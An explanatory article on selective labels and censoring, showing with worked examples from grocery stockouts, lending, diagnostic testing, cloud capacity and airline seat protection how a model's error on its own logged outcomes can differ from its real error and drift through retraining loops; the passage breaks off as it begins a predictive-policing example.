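# Why a model's error on its own logged records can understate its real error

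## What does error on a model's own records measure?

Many organisations use predictive models to make routine decisions. A grocer orders stock based on a demand forecast, and a lender grants or refuses loans based on a credit score. To check a model's accuracy, the operator compares its past predictions with what later happened and averages the errors into one figure, such as units per day or wrong predictions per hundred applicants.

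The operator takes "what later happened" from its own records, which its decision has already affected. A shop that runs out of strawberries records its sales, which may be much less than customers wanted to buy. A lender who turns someone away never learns whether that person would have repaid. So the error figure covers only the outcomes the operator could observe after its decisions, and the model may do much worse on the rest.

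### From forecast to error score

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *FreshRetailNet-50K*, a dataset of hourly sales from 898 Chinese grocery stores, describe a store that sells out of fresh strawberries at 11 in the morning. It records 100 units sold on a day when customers wanted 200. Suppose that the store had stocked exactly what its model forecast. The day then runs as follows:

1. The model forecasts demand of 100 units.
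2. The store puts 100 units on the shelf.
3. Customers want 200 units, and half of that demand goes unmet.
4. The sales system records 100, the smaller of demand and stock.
5. An analyst compares the forecast of 100 with the recorded 100 and computes an error of zero.

The forecast was 100 units too low but got a perfect score. The decision affected the record at step 4, because the forecast determined the stock and the system could not record more sales than the stock allowed. The analyst then graded the forecast against that limited sales number. With the same forecast but 250 units on the shelf, the system would have recorded 200 sales and the analyst would have found the full 100-unit error.

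It helps to have separate names for the quantities involved. The *real error* is the model's average error over all the cases that it is supposed to cover, recorded or not. The *logged error* is its average error computed only from the records that its own decisions allowed to exist. The *hidden error* is its average error on the cases whose true outcome nobody recorded. If a share r of all cases has its true outcome on record, and the operator scores only those, then

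real error = r × logged error + (1 − r) × hidden error.

The operator can compute the logged error from the log, and can usually compute r, the share of cases recorded, but the hidden error is unknown. If r is close to one, the hidden error hardly matters unless the errors on the few unrecorded cases are very large. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, its model's real error depends equally on the hidden half and the logged half.

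Shops often depart from this formula by scoring every day, including those that sold out, and treating sales as demand. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) reports that forecasting systems typically use recorded sales as the demand estimate. The logged error is then an average over all days, but on some of them it compares the forecast with sales that fell short of demand, as in the strawberry example. Leaving out the sold-out days avoids these wrong comparisons but also discards the busiest days. Either way, the error figure leaves out the unmet demand.

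Careful developers hold back part of their data as a test set, train on the rest, and measure error on cases that are new to the model. This is a sound guard against a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but it does nothing about cases missing from the log. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, approves 6,000, and holds back 1,200 of the approved ones for testing, leaving 4,800 for training. The 4,000 refused applicants are in neither set.

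*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that in credit scoring, a test set drawn from accepted applicants contains the people whom an earlier score rated least risky. It therefore does not represent everyone who applies, and results on it overstate how well a new score will perform. A larger test set does not correct this, because it only makes the estimate of the logged error more precise. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) makes the general point that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that one is trying to improve.

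### Three ways a decision limits the record

Sales capped by stock are a case of *censoring*, which means recording only a limit instead of the true value. Chen, Jin and Qin (2026), in *The Data Debt of Stockouts*, give the example of a shop that sells four units in a day. If stock remained at closing time, demand was four. If the shelf was empty, demand was at least four, and the log does not record the exact number. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, stress that censoring always affects high demand, so past sales are not a fair sample of past demand, no matter how many a firm records.

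To read an entry of "four" correctly, an analyst needs a second column with the stock level or a sellout flag. Many datasets have neither. Wang and colleagues point out that the M5, Favorita and Walmart sales data, which researchers use to compare forecasting methods, have no such flag, so a zero can mean that nobody wanted the product or that there was none to buy. In their own data, restocking at 6 in the morning usually brings the stockout rate below 2%, but the rate climbs to 26% by 8 in the evening, so evening shoppers' demand goes unrecorded far more often than morning shoppers' demand.

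When a lender refuses a loan, it still has the application, with details such as income and age, but it has no outcome, not even a limit on what the outcome could have been. Outcomes that an operator records only for cases that received a certain decision are usually called *selective labels*. In machine learning, a "label" is the true outcome attached to a case. Fraud filters also produce selective labels, because the operator never learns whether a blocked payment would have turned out to be honest.

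With selective labels, the lender's reason for refusing applicants affects whether the error figure can be corrected. If the lender decides only on attributes it keeps on file, approved and refused applicants with identical files should repay at the same rate. The approved can then in principle stand in for the refused, provided the lender approved at least some applicants of that kind. But if a loan officer overrules the score because of a court judgment missing from the file, two applicants can look the same in the data and carry quite different risks. Kozodoi and colleagues give this example and note that an error figure from approved applicants alone is misleading in both cases. In the second case, reweighting the approved applicants by their recorded attributes cannot fix it, because the reason for refusal was not recorded. The same problem arises in shops. Chen, Jin and Qin consider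 a manager who stocks up based on a forecast that is not logged, so the well-stocked days, when demand is fully visible, are not typical days.

Some cases never enter the log. For example, a customer who has found the shelf empty three times may stop asking. *Retailer response to wholesale stockouts* (2019) describes how this can happen to a tool wholesaler that supplies shops. In the short run the wholesaler loses a sale, and in the long run customers may move to more reliable suppliers, some of them permanently. The study found significant adverse effects of stockouts in four years of order and delivery records. Later purchases by the wholesaler's own retail outlet did not suffer, presumably because it had less freedom to go elsewhere.

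Absent customers are harder to account for than refused applicants. The lender can count its refusals, so it knows how large the hidden share is. The wholesaler has no list of the orders customers didn't place, so even r in the formula above is unknown. Whether those lost orders belong in the real error also depends on what the forecast is meant to predict. If it is meant to predict what customers would order from a well-stocked wholesaler, the lost orders are hidden cases and belong in the real error. If it is meant to predict only the orders that arrive, demand has really fallen, and a low forecast is correct.

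### Drift, and predictions that change the outcome

Operators already watch for *drift*, meaning changes in the world after a model is trained, such as a recession, a new competitor, or a different mix of patients. Drift makes a model worse because the past stops resembling the present. If the log still records every outcome, the logged error rises and the operator can notice.

The problem of selective recording can arise without such a change. Chen, Jin and Qin assume that the distribution of demand is the same when the shop records the log and when it uses it, yet the log may still not determine how often each level of demand occurs. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, make a similar distinction in medicine. Ordinary shift comes from changes in patients, equipment or treatment, while the problem they study comes from doctors' choices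 about whom to test. Those choices can create a relationship between a heart tracing and disease among tested patients that does not hold among the untested. The two problems can occur together, and selection can then mask drift. If demand doubles but stock stays the same, a shop that was already selling out will record the same sales as before.

A prediction can also change the outcome itself. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may prompt treatment that works, so a patient the model marked as high-risk recovers. Counting that as a false alarm would be a mistake. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that for such reasons deployed predictions should be evaluated as interventions. The strawberry case is simpler because the forecast affected only the record. Customers wanted 200 units that day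 whatever the forecast was.

Airline tickets show how the two can mix. An airline reserves, or "protects", some seats for full-fare passengers and sells the others cheaply. Some travellers will only buy the full fare, while others take a cheap seat if they can get one and pay the full fare if they cannot. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) first assumes that the airline records only the full-fare tickets it sells, so the count stops when the plane is full. It then assumes that the airline can keep counting full-fare customers after the last seat has gone. The count still depends on how many seats the airline protected, because each extra cheap seat can lead a flexible traveller to buy the cheap fare instead. Better record-keeping would therefore not fix this problem, as it would for the strawberry log. In the paper's model,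 demand for full-fare tickets is undefined until someone specifies which other tickets are on sale.

A model's prediction target should specify the decision. For example, a lender's model should predict whether an applicant would repay *if granted the loan*. That question has a definite answer even for refused applicants, although the lender has not observed it, so the model's real error has a definite value.

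### How separate fields met the problem

Medical researchers recognized this problem early. To find out how accurate a diagnostic test is, they compare it with a definitive check, but doctors tend to order that check only when the first test looks bad. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only when a man's PSA is above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information on how many men below it have cancer. Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in 1978, and Begg and Greenes, who called it *verification bias*, published a correction in 1983. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had this bias without the investigators knowing. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies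 in Radiology* explains that when only patients with a positive result get the definitive check, a study overestimates sensitivity (the share of sick people whom the test catches) but underestimates specificity (the share of healthy people whom it clears).

Researchers in other fields mostly found the problem independently and gave it new names. In airline pricing, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, worked out when repeated forecasting from past full-fare sales steadily reduces revenue and the number of seats held for full-fare customers. Machine learning researchers took up the problem in 2017, when Lakkaraju and colleagues published *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their leading example was bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so records of past releases are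 a poor basis for judging an algorithm that would release different people. The newest name, prediction-induced censoring, comes from cloud computing. Chen, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring*, study operators who forecast demand for generative AI services and allocate capacity to match. When demand exceeds the allocation, the operator observes only the allocation. They say earlier inventory research mostly treats this cut-off as an outside constraint. That seems too strong, because the inventory literature that Kumar and Mouchtaki review includes two decades of work on shops that vary their stock levels partly to learn about demand.

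## Why can the logged error be lower than the real error?

Consider one fixed model, with no retraining, and an operator who scores only the cases whose true outcome is on record. With r again standing for the share of cases on record, subtracting the logged error from both sides of the formula for the real error gives

real error − logged error = (1 − r) × (hidden error − logged error).

The gap is small if few cases go unrecorded, or if the model's error is about the same on recorded and unrecorded cases. If a lender refuses only 2% of applicants, its logged error can be off by at most two percentage points, even if its model is wrong about every applicant it refused. If a lender refuses half of its applicants by tossing a coin, the gap is zero on average, because the refused applicants are as easy to predict as the approved ones. The logged error is too low when the model does worse on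 the unrecorded cases, and too high when it does better on them.

Stricter lending tends to increase both factors, because more applicants go unrecorded and those accepted are safer. In a simulated loan market, Kozodoi and colleagues found that the gap between performance on accepted applicants and performance on a representative sample grew as the lender accepted fewer people.

### A lender whose model is exactly right

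Suppose that half of a lender's applicants repay with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.55. The model gives every applicant exactly the right probability. Both numbers are above one half, so its best guess for everyone is "repays". The lender grants a loan only if the probability is above 0.8. Out of 1,000 applicants:

| | Probability 0.95 | Probability 0.55 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
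| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Lender's decision | loan | refusal | |
| Would repay | 475 | 275 | 750 |
| Would default | 25 | 225 | 250 |
| Error of the guess "repays" | 5% (logged) | 45% (hidden) | 25% (real) |

The lender sees 25 defaults in 500 loans and computes an error of 5%. The real error is 25%, which is 20 percentage points higher. The formula gives the same difference: 0.5 × (45 − 5) = 20.

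The model's real error of 25% is the lowest possible with this information about the applicants, because the outcomes themselves are uncertain. The logged error is lower because the lender recorded the outcomes that were nearly certain and left out the ones close to a coin toss. The gap remains if we score the predicted probabilities instead of the yes-or-no guesses. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is 0.0475 on the log and 0.1475 over all applicants.

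One might object that the lender never acted on the guess "repays" for the people it refused. If we score its decisions instead, a refusal is wrong whenever the applicant would have repaid, which is true of 275 people. Adding the 25 bad loans makes 300 wrong decisions, or 30%, so the gap gets wider. (That doesn't make it a bad lender. If a default costs much more than a repaid loan earns, refusing people who would probably repay can be sensible.)

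A model that does make mistakes can produce the same log. If the second group's true repayment probability were 0.35 and the model still predicted 0.55, the hidden error would be 65% and the real error 35%, but the logged error would stay at 5%.

### A shop that scores its forecast against sales

The gap formula does not apply to a shop that treats sales as demand on sold-out days. Suppose daily demand is 60, 80, 100, 120 or 140 units, each equally likely. The model forecasts 100 and the shop stocks 100, so it never sells more than 100.

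| Demand | Sales | Error against sales | Error against demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 140 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| **Average: 100** | **88** | **12** | **24** |

The mean absolute error, the average size of the miss in units, is 12 against sales and 24 against demand. Measured against sales, every sold-out day has an error of zero, including the two days when customers wanted more than the shop had.

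The 12 missing units are the average unmet demand, (20 + 40) / 5. If a shop stocks at least as much as it forecasts, then on any day when demand exceeds stock, its error against sales is lower than the true error by the number of units customers wanted but could not get. If the shop stocked 120 on the same forecast of 100, its logged error would be 20 and only 4 units would be missing.

The forecast of 100 units equals average demand, but average sales are only 88, so the forecast looks 12 units too high. A shop that retrained its model on these sales would lower the forecast.

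The gap can be larger in cost than in units. Kumar and Mouchtaki study the *newsvendor problem*, in which a shop orders before it knows demand and pays one cost for each unsold unit and another for each unit of unmet demand. Suppose these costs are 1 and 4. With forecast and stock at 100, the shop has on average 12 unsold units and 12 units of unmet demand, which cost 12 + 48 = 60. Scored against sales, which omit unmet demand, the cost appears to be 12. If the shop raised both forecast and stock to 120, the true cost would fall to 40 but the apparent cost would double to 24, so a manager who compared the two policies on sales data would choose to stock 100, the worse policy.

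### When the logged error is too high

Analysts who know about censoring often drop the sold-out days. In the stock example, that removes every day with demand of 100 or more, including the one day when the forecast was exactly right. The remaining days have demand of 60 and 80 and errors of 40 and 20, so the logged error is 30, which is above the real error of 24. The share recorded is now two fifths and the hidden error is 20, so the gap formula gives 0.6 × (20 − 30) = −6.

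This result depends on how the shop records days when it sells out. On the day with demand of 100, the shop sold its last unit to its last customer, so no demand went unmet. Most shops could not tell that day apart from one with unmet demand, but Kumar and Mouchtaki's model assumes an indicator that distinguishes the two. A shop with such an indicator would keep the day, and its logged error would be 20, below the real error.

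Treating sales as demand can also overstate the error if the shop stocks less than it forecasts. Suppose the model forecasts 120 but the supplier delivers only 80. On a day with demand of 120, the shop sells 80 and logs an error of 40, even though the forecast was exactly right. Over the five demand levels, the error averages 44 against sales and 28 against demand.

In lending, too, the logged error can be higher than the real error. Suppose the cut-off is still 0.8, but half of the applicants repay with probability 0.85 and the other half with probability 0.05. The model predicts "repays" for the first half and "defaults" for the second. The logged error is 15%, the hidden error 5% and the real error 10%. The logged error is higher because the lender still refuses the bad risks, but they are now easier to predict than the applicants it accepts.

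The gap between the logged error and the real error depends on how uncertain the recorded outcomes are compared with the unrecorded ones. If a model gives correct probabilities and predicts the likelier outcome, its chance of being wrong about a case with probability q is the smaller of q and 1 − q. The logged error is therefore too low if the decisions result mostly in records of cases with q near 0 or 1, and too high if most of the recorded cases have q near one half.

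Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, showed that the same model's logged error can be lower or higher than its real error. They drew 10,000 simulated cases from a known formula and used that formula as the model, so its probabilities were correct. Over all cases, the model correctly classified 75% of the positives and 75% of the negatives, for an error of 25%, and a randomly chosen record gave the same result. When they made clear-cut cases more likely to enter the record, both rates rose to 85% and the measured error fell to 15%. When they favoured borderline cases, both rates fell to 63% and the measured error rose to 37%.

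Corbin and colleagues then looked at a realistic case where a model removes the easy cases from its own log. Hospitals order many blood tests whose results are predictable. The researchers trained models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of three tests (hematocrit, troponin I and sodium). An alert would advise doctors to skip a test when the model was confident of the result, and each skipped test would take an easy case out of the log. To simulate this, they deleted the results of all tests in the 2020 data that would have triggered an alert.

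The paper measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen abnormal result above a randomly chosen normal one. The AUROC on the remaining tests was up to 20% below the actual AUROC. The paper warns that a hospital could therefore withdraw a successful tool. The simulation assumed that doctors obey every alert. If doctors ignored some alerts, some of the easy cases would stay in the log.

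Doctors can also fill the log with harder cases when no model is involved. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, used data on 54,746 younger women from the UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers used published incidence statistics to set the rate for all the women at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among the untested. A model that predicted "no cancer" for everyone would therefore have a logged error of 3% and a real error of 2%.

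### When the model is right only about the recorded cases

The lender's model gave correct probabilities for both approved and refused applicants, but a model trained on a log may not. Corbin and colleagues consider it plausible that a model does better on the kinds of cases that are more likely to be recorded, because it sees more of them in training. This would raise the error on unrecorded cases relative to the logged error, in addition to any difference in how uncertain the cases' outcomes are.

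More training data might fix this if the model had too few examples of some kinds of patient. It does not help if doctors choose whom to test using *unrecorded reasons*, meaning information that influences the decision and predicts the outcome but is missing from the log. Schubert and colleagues worked out how this can happen with a model that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. They split heart disease into a kind that the ECG can reveal and a kind that it cannot. Doctors have other clues, such as symptoms and blood results, so they test some patients whose ECG looks harmless.

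In their simulation, a warning sign outside the ECG appears in 90% of patients with the undetectable disease and 10% of everyone else. Doctors test 90% of the patients who have the sign. Of those without it, they test 5% if the ECG looks as harmless as possible, rising to 90% if it looks as worrying as possible. Among patients with the most harmless ECGs, the chances of being tested are

- with the undetectable disease: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815
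- without it: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of undetectable disease among the tested patients in this group are about six times the odds in the whole population (0.815 / 0.135). Among the untested patients, they are about a fifth of the population odds (0.185 / 0.865). Doctors test 90% of patients with the most worrying ECGs, whether or not they have undetectable disease, so the odds do not change for those patients.

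A model trained on tested patients therefore learns that a harmless-looking ECG carries a considerable risk. This is true of the tested patients, because a doctor had another reason to worry about most of those with such an ECG, but it is false for untested patients, and the model may rank them in the wrong order. Schubert and colleagues calculated the ideal scores from the simulation's known probabilities, without fitting a model to a sample, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failure. The failure got worse as testing became more selective.

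The gap can be large even when no decision depends on unrecorded reasons. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that overrode some of its model's decisions using a feature hidden from the model, and varied the share of decisions it overrode. When they used only accepted applicants to estimate the default rate among the applicants the model ranked safest, the estimate was too low at every level of overriding, including none, by 0.21 on average. Even with no overriding, the estimate is too low because it is based on the safest people in a group that the lender has already filtered for safety.

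### Why more records of the same kind do not close the gap

With 100 loans, the lender in the applicant example would usually find a logged error within about four percentage points of 5%. With 10,000 loans, it would usually be within half a point. The estimate tends to get closer to 5% as the lender logs more loans, even though the real error is 25%.

Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback*, put this into a formula. A bank starts with n borrowers drawn fairly from the whole population, m of whom have credit scores below its cut-off. It then adds k borrowers, all above the cut-off. (The analysis treats people who repay and people who default separately, so these numbers refer to one of the two groups.) Let α be the true share of the group below the cut-off. The bank uses its records to estimate what share of the group has a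 credit score below any given value. The probability that its worst estimate is off by η or more is at most

2 exp[−2m(η − |α − m/n|)² / min(α, m/n)²] + 2 exp[−2(n − m + k)(η − 2|α − m/n|)² / min(1 − α, (n − m)/n)²].

The number of new borrowers, k, appears only in the second term. Suppose there are 1,000 initial borrowers, 500 of them below the cut-off, with α = 0.5 and η = 0.02. Before any new borrowers arrive, each term is about 0.40. After 10,000 new borrowers, the second term is practically zero, but the first is still 0.40. An upper limit that stops falling doesn't prove that the actual error does too, but here the bank's estimates below the cut-off still rest on the same 500 people.

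Yang and colleagues also tested the standard machine learning formulas for calculating an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on new cases and its error on the training data. These formulas require the training data to be a fair sample. In a simulation, the bank started with 50 people who would repay and 50 who would not, then accepted only those above its cut-off from 50,000 more applicants. Three of the four limits tested were smaller than the true gap, so the model was less accurate than they implied. The fourth was too loose to be useful at that sample size and would eventually fall below the true gap too.

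Inventory data have the same problem. Kumar and Mouchtaki measure *regret*, a shop's extra cost compared with a shop that knows the true distribution of demand. If all past stock levels were below some fixed limit and demand can exceed it, more sales records cannot eliminate the worst-case regret, because demand patterns that differ only above the limit produce the same sales. If the two highest demand levels in the stock example were 200 and 300 instead of 120 and 140, the sales would not change and the logged error would still be 12, but the real error would be 72.

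They also examined a policy based on the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard correction for censored data. The estimator treats sold-out days as evidence that demand was at least as high as stock. The policy's worst-case performance levelled off after only tens of observations.

### Measures that the log cannot supply

Some common measures of accuracy can't be computed from a selective log because it lacks the necessary counts. One is *recall*, also called sensitivity, which is the share of positives that a model catches. Suppose the lender counts people who would repay as positives, and an approval as catching one. It approved 475 of the 750 people who would have repaid, so its recall is 63%. But the lender can't compute that figure, because it refused the other 275 and never checked whether they would have repaid.

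If it computes the measures from approved applicants anyway, it gets these results:

| Measure | From approved applicants | Over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 95% |
| Recall: share of good borrowers approved | 100% | 63% |
| Specificity: share of defaulters refused | 0% | 90% |

The recall of 100% and specificity of 0% contain no information about the model. Any lender that looks only at the applicants it approved will get these figures, because it approved every borrower in that group, good or bad. Precision can still be measured because it concerns only approved applicants.

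The operator of a fraud filter can't measure its precision either. The filter blocks the payments it flags as fraudulent, and the operator never learns which of them were honest. The operator therefore can't compute what share of blocked payments were fraudulent, or what share of all fraud the filter blocked.

If the outcome affects whether a case is recorded, different measures can be wrong. Corbin and colleagues ran two simulations in which one outcome was twice as likely to be recorded as the other. Recall and specificity both stayed at their true value of 75%, because the recorded positives were a fair sample of all positives and the recorded negatives a fair sample of all negatives. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was wrong. Precision would also be wrong. If half of all cases are positive and negatives are twice as likely to be recorded,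 a true precision of 75% appears as 60%.

These missing counts can matter in law. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires "appropriate levels of accuracy" and argues that assessments based only on observed outcomes may be incorrect. In its bail example, if the people a court detained would not have reoffended, the recorded outcomes overstate accuracy and leave out the people who lost their liberty because of the error.

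*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. It applies standard accuracy measures only to patients whose outcome is certain, and evaluates predictions for the rest separately, using experts' judgments of what would have happened to them.

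## Why can logged error fall while real error grows?

Most operators retrain their models on the latest records every few weeks or months, then use the new version to make the decisions that produce the next records. If a low forecast has capped a shop's sales, the next forecast is based on sales that are already too low. Logged error can then fall while real error grows, even though customers behave as before.

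### The loop in the stock example

A shop that treats its sales as demand goes through the same four steps each time it retrains:

1. The model forecasts demand, and the shop stocks that amount.
2. On days when customers want more, the shop sells out and logs its stock as its sales.
3. Average logged sales are therefore lower than average demand.
4. The shop sets the next forecast to average logged sales, which lowers its stock.

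In the earlier example, the shop's daily demand is 60, 80, 100, 120 or 140 units, each equally likely. Suppose each round lasts long enough for every level to occur equally often.

| Round | Forecast and stock | Average logged sales | Logged error | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 88 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 88 | 80.8 | 7.2 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 80.8 | 76.48 | 4.32 | 27.84 |
| 4 | 76.48 | 73.18 | 3.30 | 30.11 |
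| … | … | … | … | … |
| End | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

In round 2, for example, the shop has 88 units on the shelf and sells 60, 80, 88, 88 and 88. The forecast misses those sales by an average of 7.2 units (28, 8, 0, 0 and 0), but it misses demand by an average of 26.4 (28, 8, 12, 32 and 52).

The shop stocks what it forecasts, so sales can never exceed the forecast, and the logged error is the forecast minus average sales. Average sales also become the next forecast, so the logged error equals the next cut in the forecast, which is 12 units when it drops from 100 to 88 and 7.2 units when it drops from 88 to 80.8. As the cuts get smaller, the model looks more accurate. Meanwhile, average unmet demand, which is the difference between the real error and the logged error, grows from 12 units a day to 40.

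Once the forecast is below 80, the shop has stock left over only on its quietest days, and each retraining moves the forecast a fifth of the way to 60. By round 10 the forecast is 64.3, the logged error is 0.9 and the real error is 37.4. At a forecast of 60, the shop sells exactly 60 units every day, so retraining gives 60 again. If an unsold unit costs 1 and a unit of unmet demand costs 4, the true daily cost has then risen from 60 to 160, while the part the shop can see, the cost of unsold units, has fallen from 12 to zero.

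If a shop averages all its past sales instead of only the latest round, its forecast still falls, but more slowly. The fourth forecast is 82.48 instead of 76.48. Dropping the sold-out days makes the forecast fall faster. Only the days with demand of 60 and 80 remain after the first round, so the forecast drops to 70 and then to 60. At 60, every day sells out and the shop has no records left to train on.

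*Censored Data Forecasting* simulated a similar loop over 365 days, with nobody correcting the forecasts. Each day the shop stocked enough to cover its forecast plus a safety margin, set to avoid selling out on a target share of days. When the target was 80% and the shop used a standard forecasting model that treated sales as demand, it avoided selling out on only 50.9% of days, and its forecasts were on average 12 units too low. The paper calls this outcome unrealistic because an inventory manager would notice the shortages and overrule the model.

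### Cloud capacity: why the drift goes downwards

The stock example uses one particular set of demand levels, but Chen and colleagues prove a more general result in their work on prediction-induced censoring. In their setting, a cloud operator flags each period in which demand exceeded the capacity it had allocated. The result concerns a naive learner that discards the flagged records and combines the rest with older data in which demand was fully visible.

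Let D be demand, A the allocation, and ρ the weight that the learner gives to the new records. The learner then fits its forecast to

(1 − ρ) × E[D] + ρ × E[D | D ≤ A],

where E[D] is average demand and E[D | D ≤ A] is average demand over the periods when the allocation was sufficient. Proposition 1 states that this target is below E[D] whenever there is some chance of a shortage.

The proof divides the periods into those with a shortage and those without. Demand is above A in every period with a shortage and at most A in every other period, so average demand is higher in the first group. The overall average lies between the two group averages, so it is above the average for periods without a shortage. Giving any weight to that lower average reduces the target by ρ times the difference between the lower average and the overall average. Even an operator that starts with the right average,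 A = E[D], will therefore cut its allocation at the next update.

The proposition gives the direction of the drift but not its size. Suppose the shop in the stock example has a flag that distinguishes unmet demand from an exact sell-out. If it trains only on new, unflagged days (ρ = 1), its forecasts run 100, 80, 70, 60. If it gives half the weight to old records of true demand (ρ = 0.5), they run 100, 90, 85 and then stay at 85. The logged error, computed on the unflagged days, falls from 20 to 15, while the real error rises from 24 to 27. The old records limit the drift but don't remove the bias. Chen and colleagues describe the drift into a "censoring trap" as inevitable even with historical data. They are right about the bias, but their description could suggest a larger fall in the forecasts than the proposition proves.

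The paper then tests its own remedy, a system called PIC-RL. After a shortage, PIC-RL estimates how much demand it missed, assuming that demand is normally distributed. It penalises each consecutive shortage more heavily, which pushes the allocation up until it covers demand again.

The tests use three records of computing demand from Alibaba Cloud, one from recommendation services over 31 days and two from an image-generation service over 23 hours. The researchers had the full demand series and simulated censoring by hiding the part above each system's allocation, so they could measure the real error. On one of the image-generation records, with demand scaled to run from 0 to 1, PIC-RL's average error was 0.0104, compared with 0.0161 without the estimate of missed demand. SPO+, a method that assumes true demand is always observed, had an error of 0.0466.

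The researchers who ran these comparisons were promoting their own method. They built most of the rival systems by replacing one part of PIC-RL with a published alternative, so the table gives little evidence of how those alternatives perform in their intended setups. They claim that PIC-RL consistently has the lowest error and cost, but on the other image-generation record a version with a different forecasting component had a lower cost (4.3 against 5.4). The test period was also less than five hours long, since it was the final fifth of a 23-hour record. The experiments do support the narrower point that a system does better if it uses the information in a shortage. But they do not show what error the operator would have computed from its own log, because every score compares allocations with true demand.

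### Airline seats: when protection levels fall, and when they do not

Airlines encountered this loop decades ago. Kleywegt and colleagues call it the spiral-down effect. Because the airline has the wrong model of its customers, its full-fare sales, revenue and protection level (the number of seats it holds for full-fare passengers) all fall from one flight to the next.

The airline in the model sets the protection level by Littlewood's rule, a standard formula from 1972. Under this rule, the airline holds back a seat as long as the expected income from selling it at full fare is higher than the cheap fare. If the cheap fare is 70% of the full fare, the airline should hold a seat only while the chance of selling it at full fare is above 70%. To apply the rule, the airline needs the probability distribution of full-fare demand, which it estimates from earlier flights.

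The airline wrongly assumes that this distribution does not depend on the protection level. When it holds fewer seats for full-fare customers, more of the passengers who pay full fare only if they must can buy cheaper tickets. The airline then counts fewer full-fare customers and holds even fewer seats. The forecasting method itself is sound, since its estimates would settle on the right distribution if the observations did not keep shifting.

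Kleywegt and colleagues simulated a 100-seat flight with fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 passengers who want only the cheap fare arrive first, then 50 flexible ones, then 50 who buy only the full fare. The best protection level, meaning the number of seats held back for the full fare, is 95. The airline wrongly believes it has 75 customers of each inflexible kind, which gives a mediocre level of 70. Updating the estimate from sales makes the choice much worse. In all ten simulated runs, the level started at 100 and fell towards the worst possible value. With hardly any seats held back, the first two groups fill most of the plane at the cheap fare.

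Eijken's 2009 thesis, *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, is based on the 2006 journal paper and works through a case with no randomness. The plane has 60 seats, the fares are 400 and 100, and exactly 50 flexible customers want to fly. The airline starts with the best protection level and counts every request for a full-fare ticket, including any it cannot serve.

| Flights | Seats held | Full-fare tickets | Cheap tickets | Revenue |
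|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

Ten seats stay empty on every flight, so the airline always counts ten fewer full-fare customers than it held seats for. Using Littlewood's rule, it then holds the number of seats that three quarters of the past counts do not exceed. It switches to a new, lower count only when that count makes up enough of the past counts, so each stage lasts longer than the one before.

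By flight 1,025 the airline reserves no seats for full-fare passengers. Its estimate of full-fare demand converges to zero, and it observes no full-fare sales, so its forecast matches its records. But 50 people would pay the full fare if no cheap seats were on sale.

If exactly 60 flexible customers wanted the 60 seats, the count would equal the number of seats held, and the protection level would stay wherever it started. If 70 wanted them, the count would exceed the number of seats held by ten, so the level would rise to 70 and everyone on board would pay the full fare. The same mistaken model can therefore lead to the worst decision or the best one, depending on whether the plane has spare seats.

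With random demand, whether the protection level rises or falls can also depend on the fares. Eijken describes a version in which the count of full-fare customers follows a normal distribution whose average is the current protection level. The level falls if the cheap fare is more than half the full fare and rises if it is less than half. When it falls, Littlewood's rule sets the level below average estimated demand, the next counts centre on this lower level, and the rule sets the next level lower still. The spiral cannot start if there are no flexible customers, the cheap-fare customers arrive first, and the airline counts every full-fare request, because the count then does not depend on how many seats the airline protected.

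### Police patrols: a small difference becomes a total one

Police learn of some crimes only because an officer was there to see them. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study a force that sends officers wherever past records show the most crime. They simplify the problem to one officer and two areas, and model it with an urn of coloured balls.

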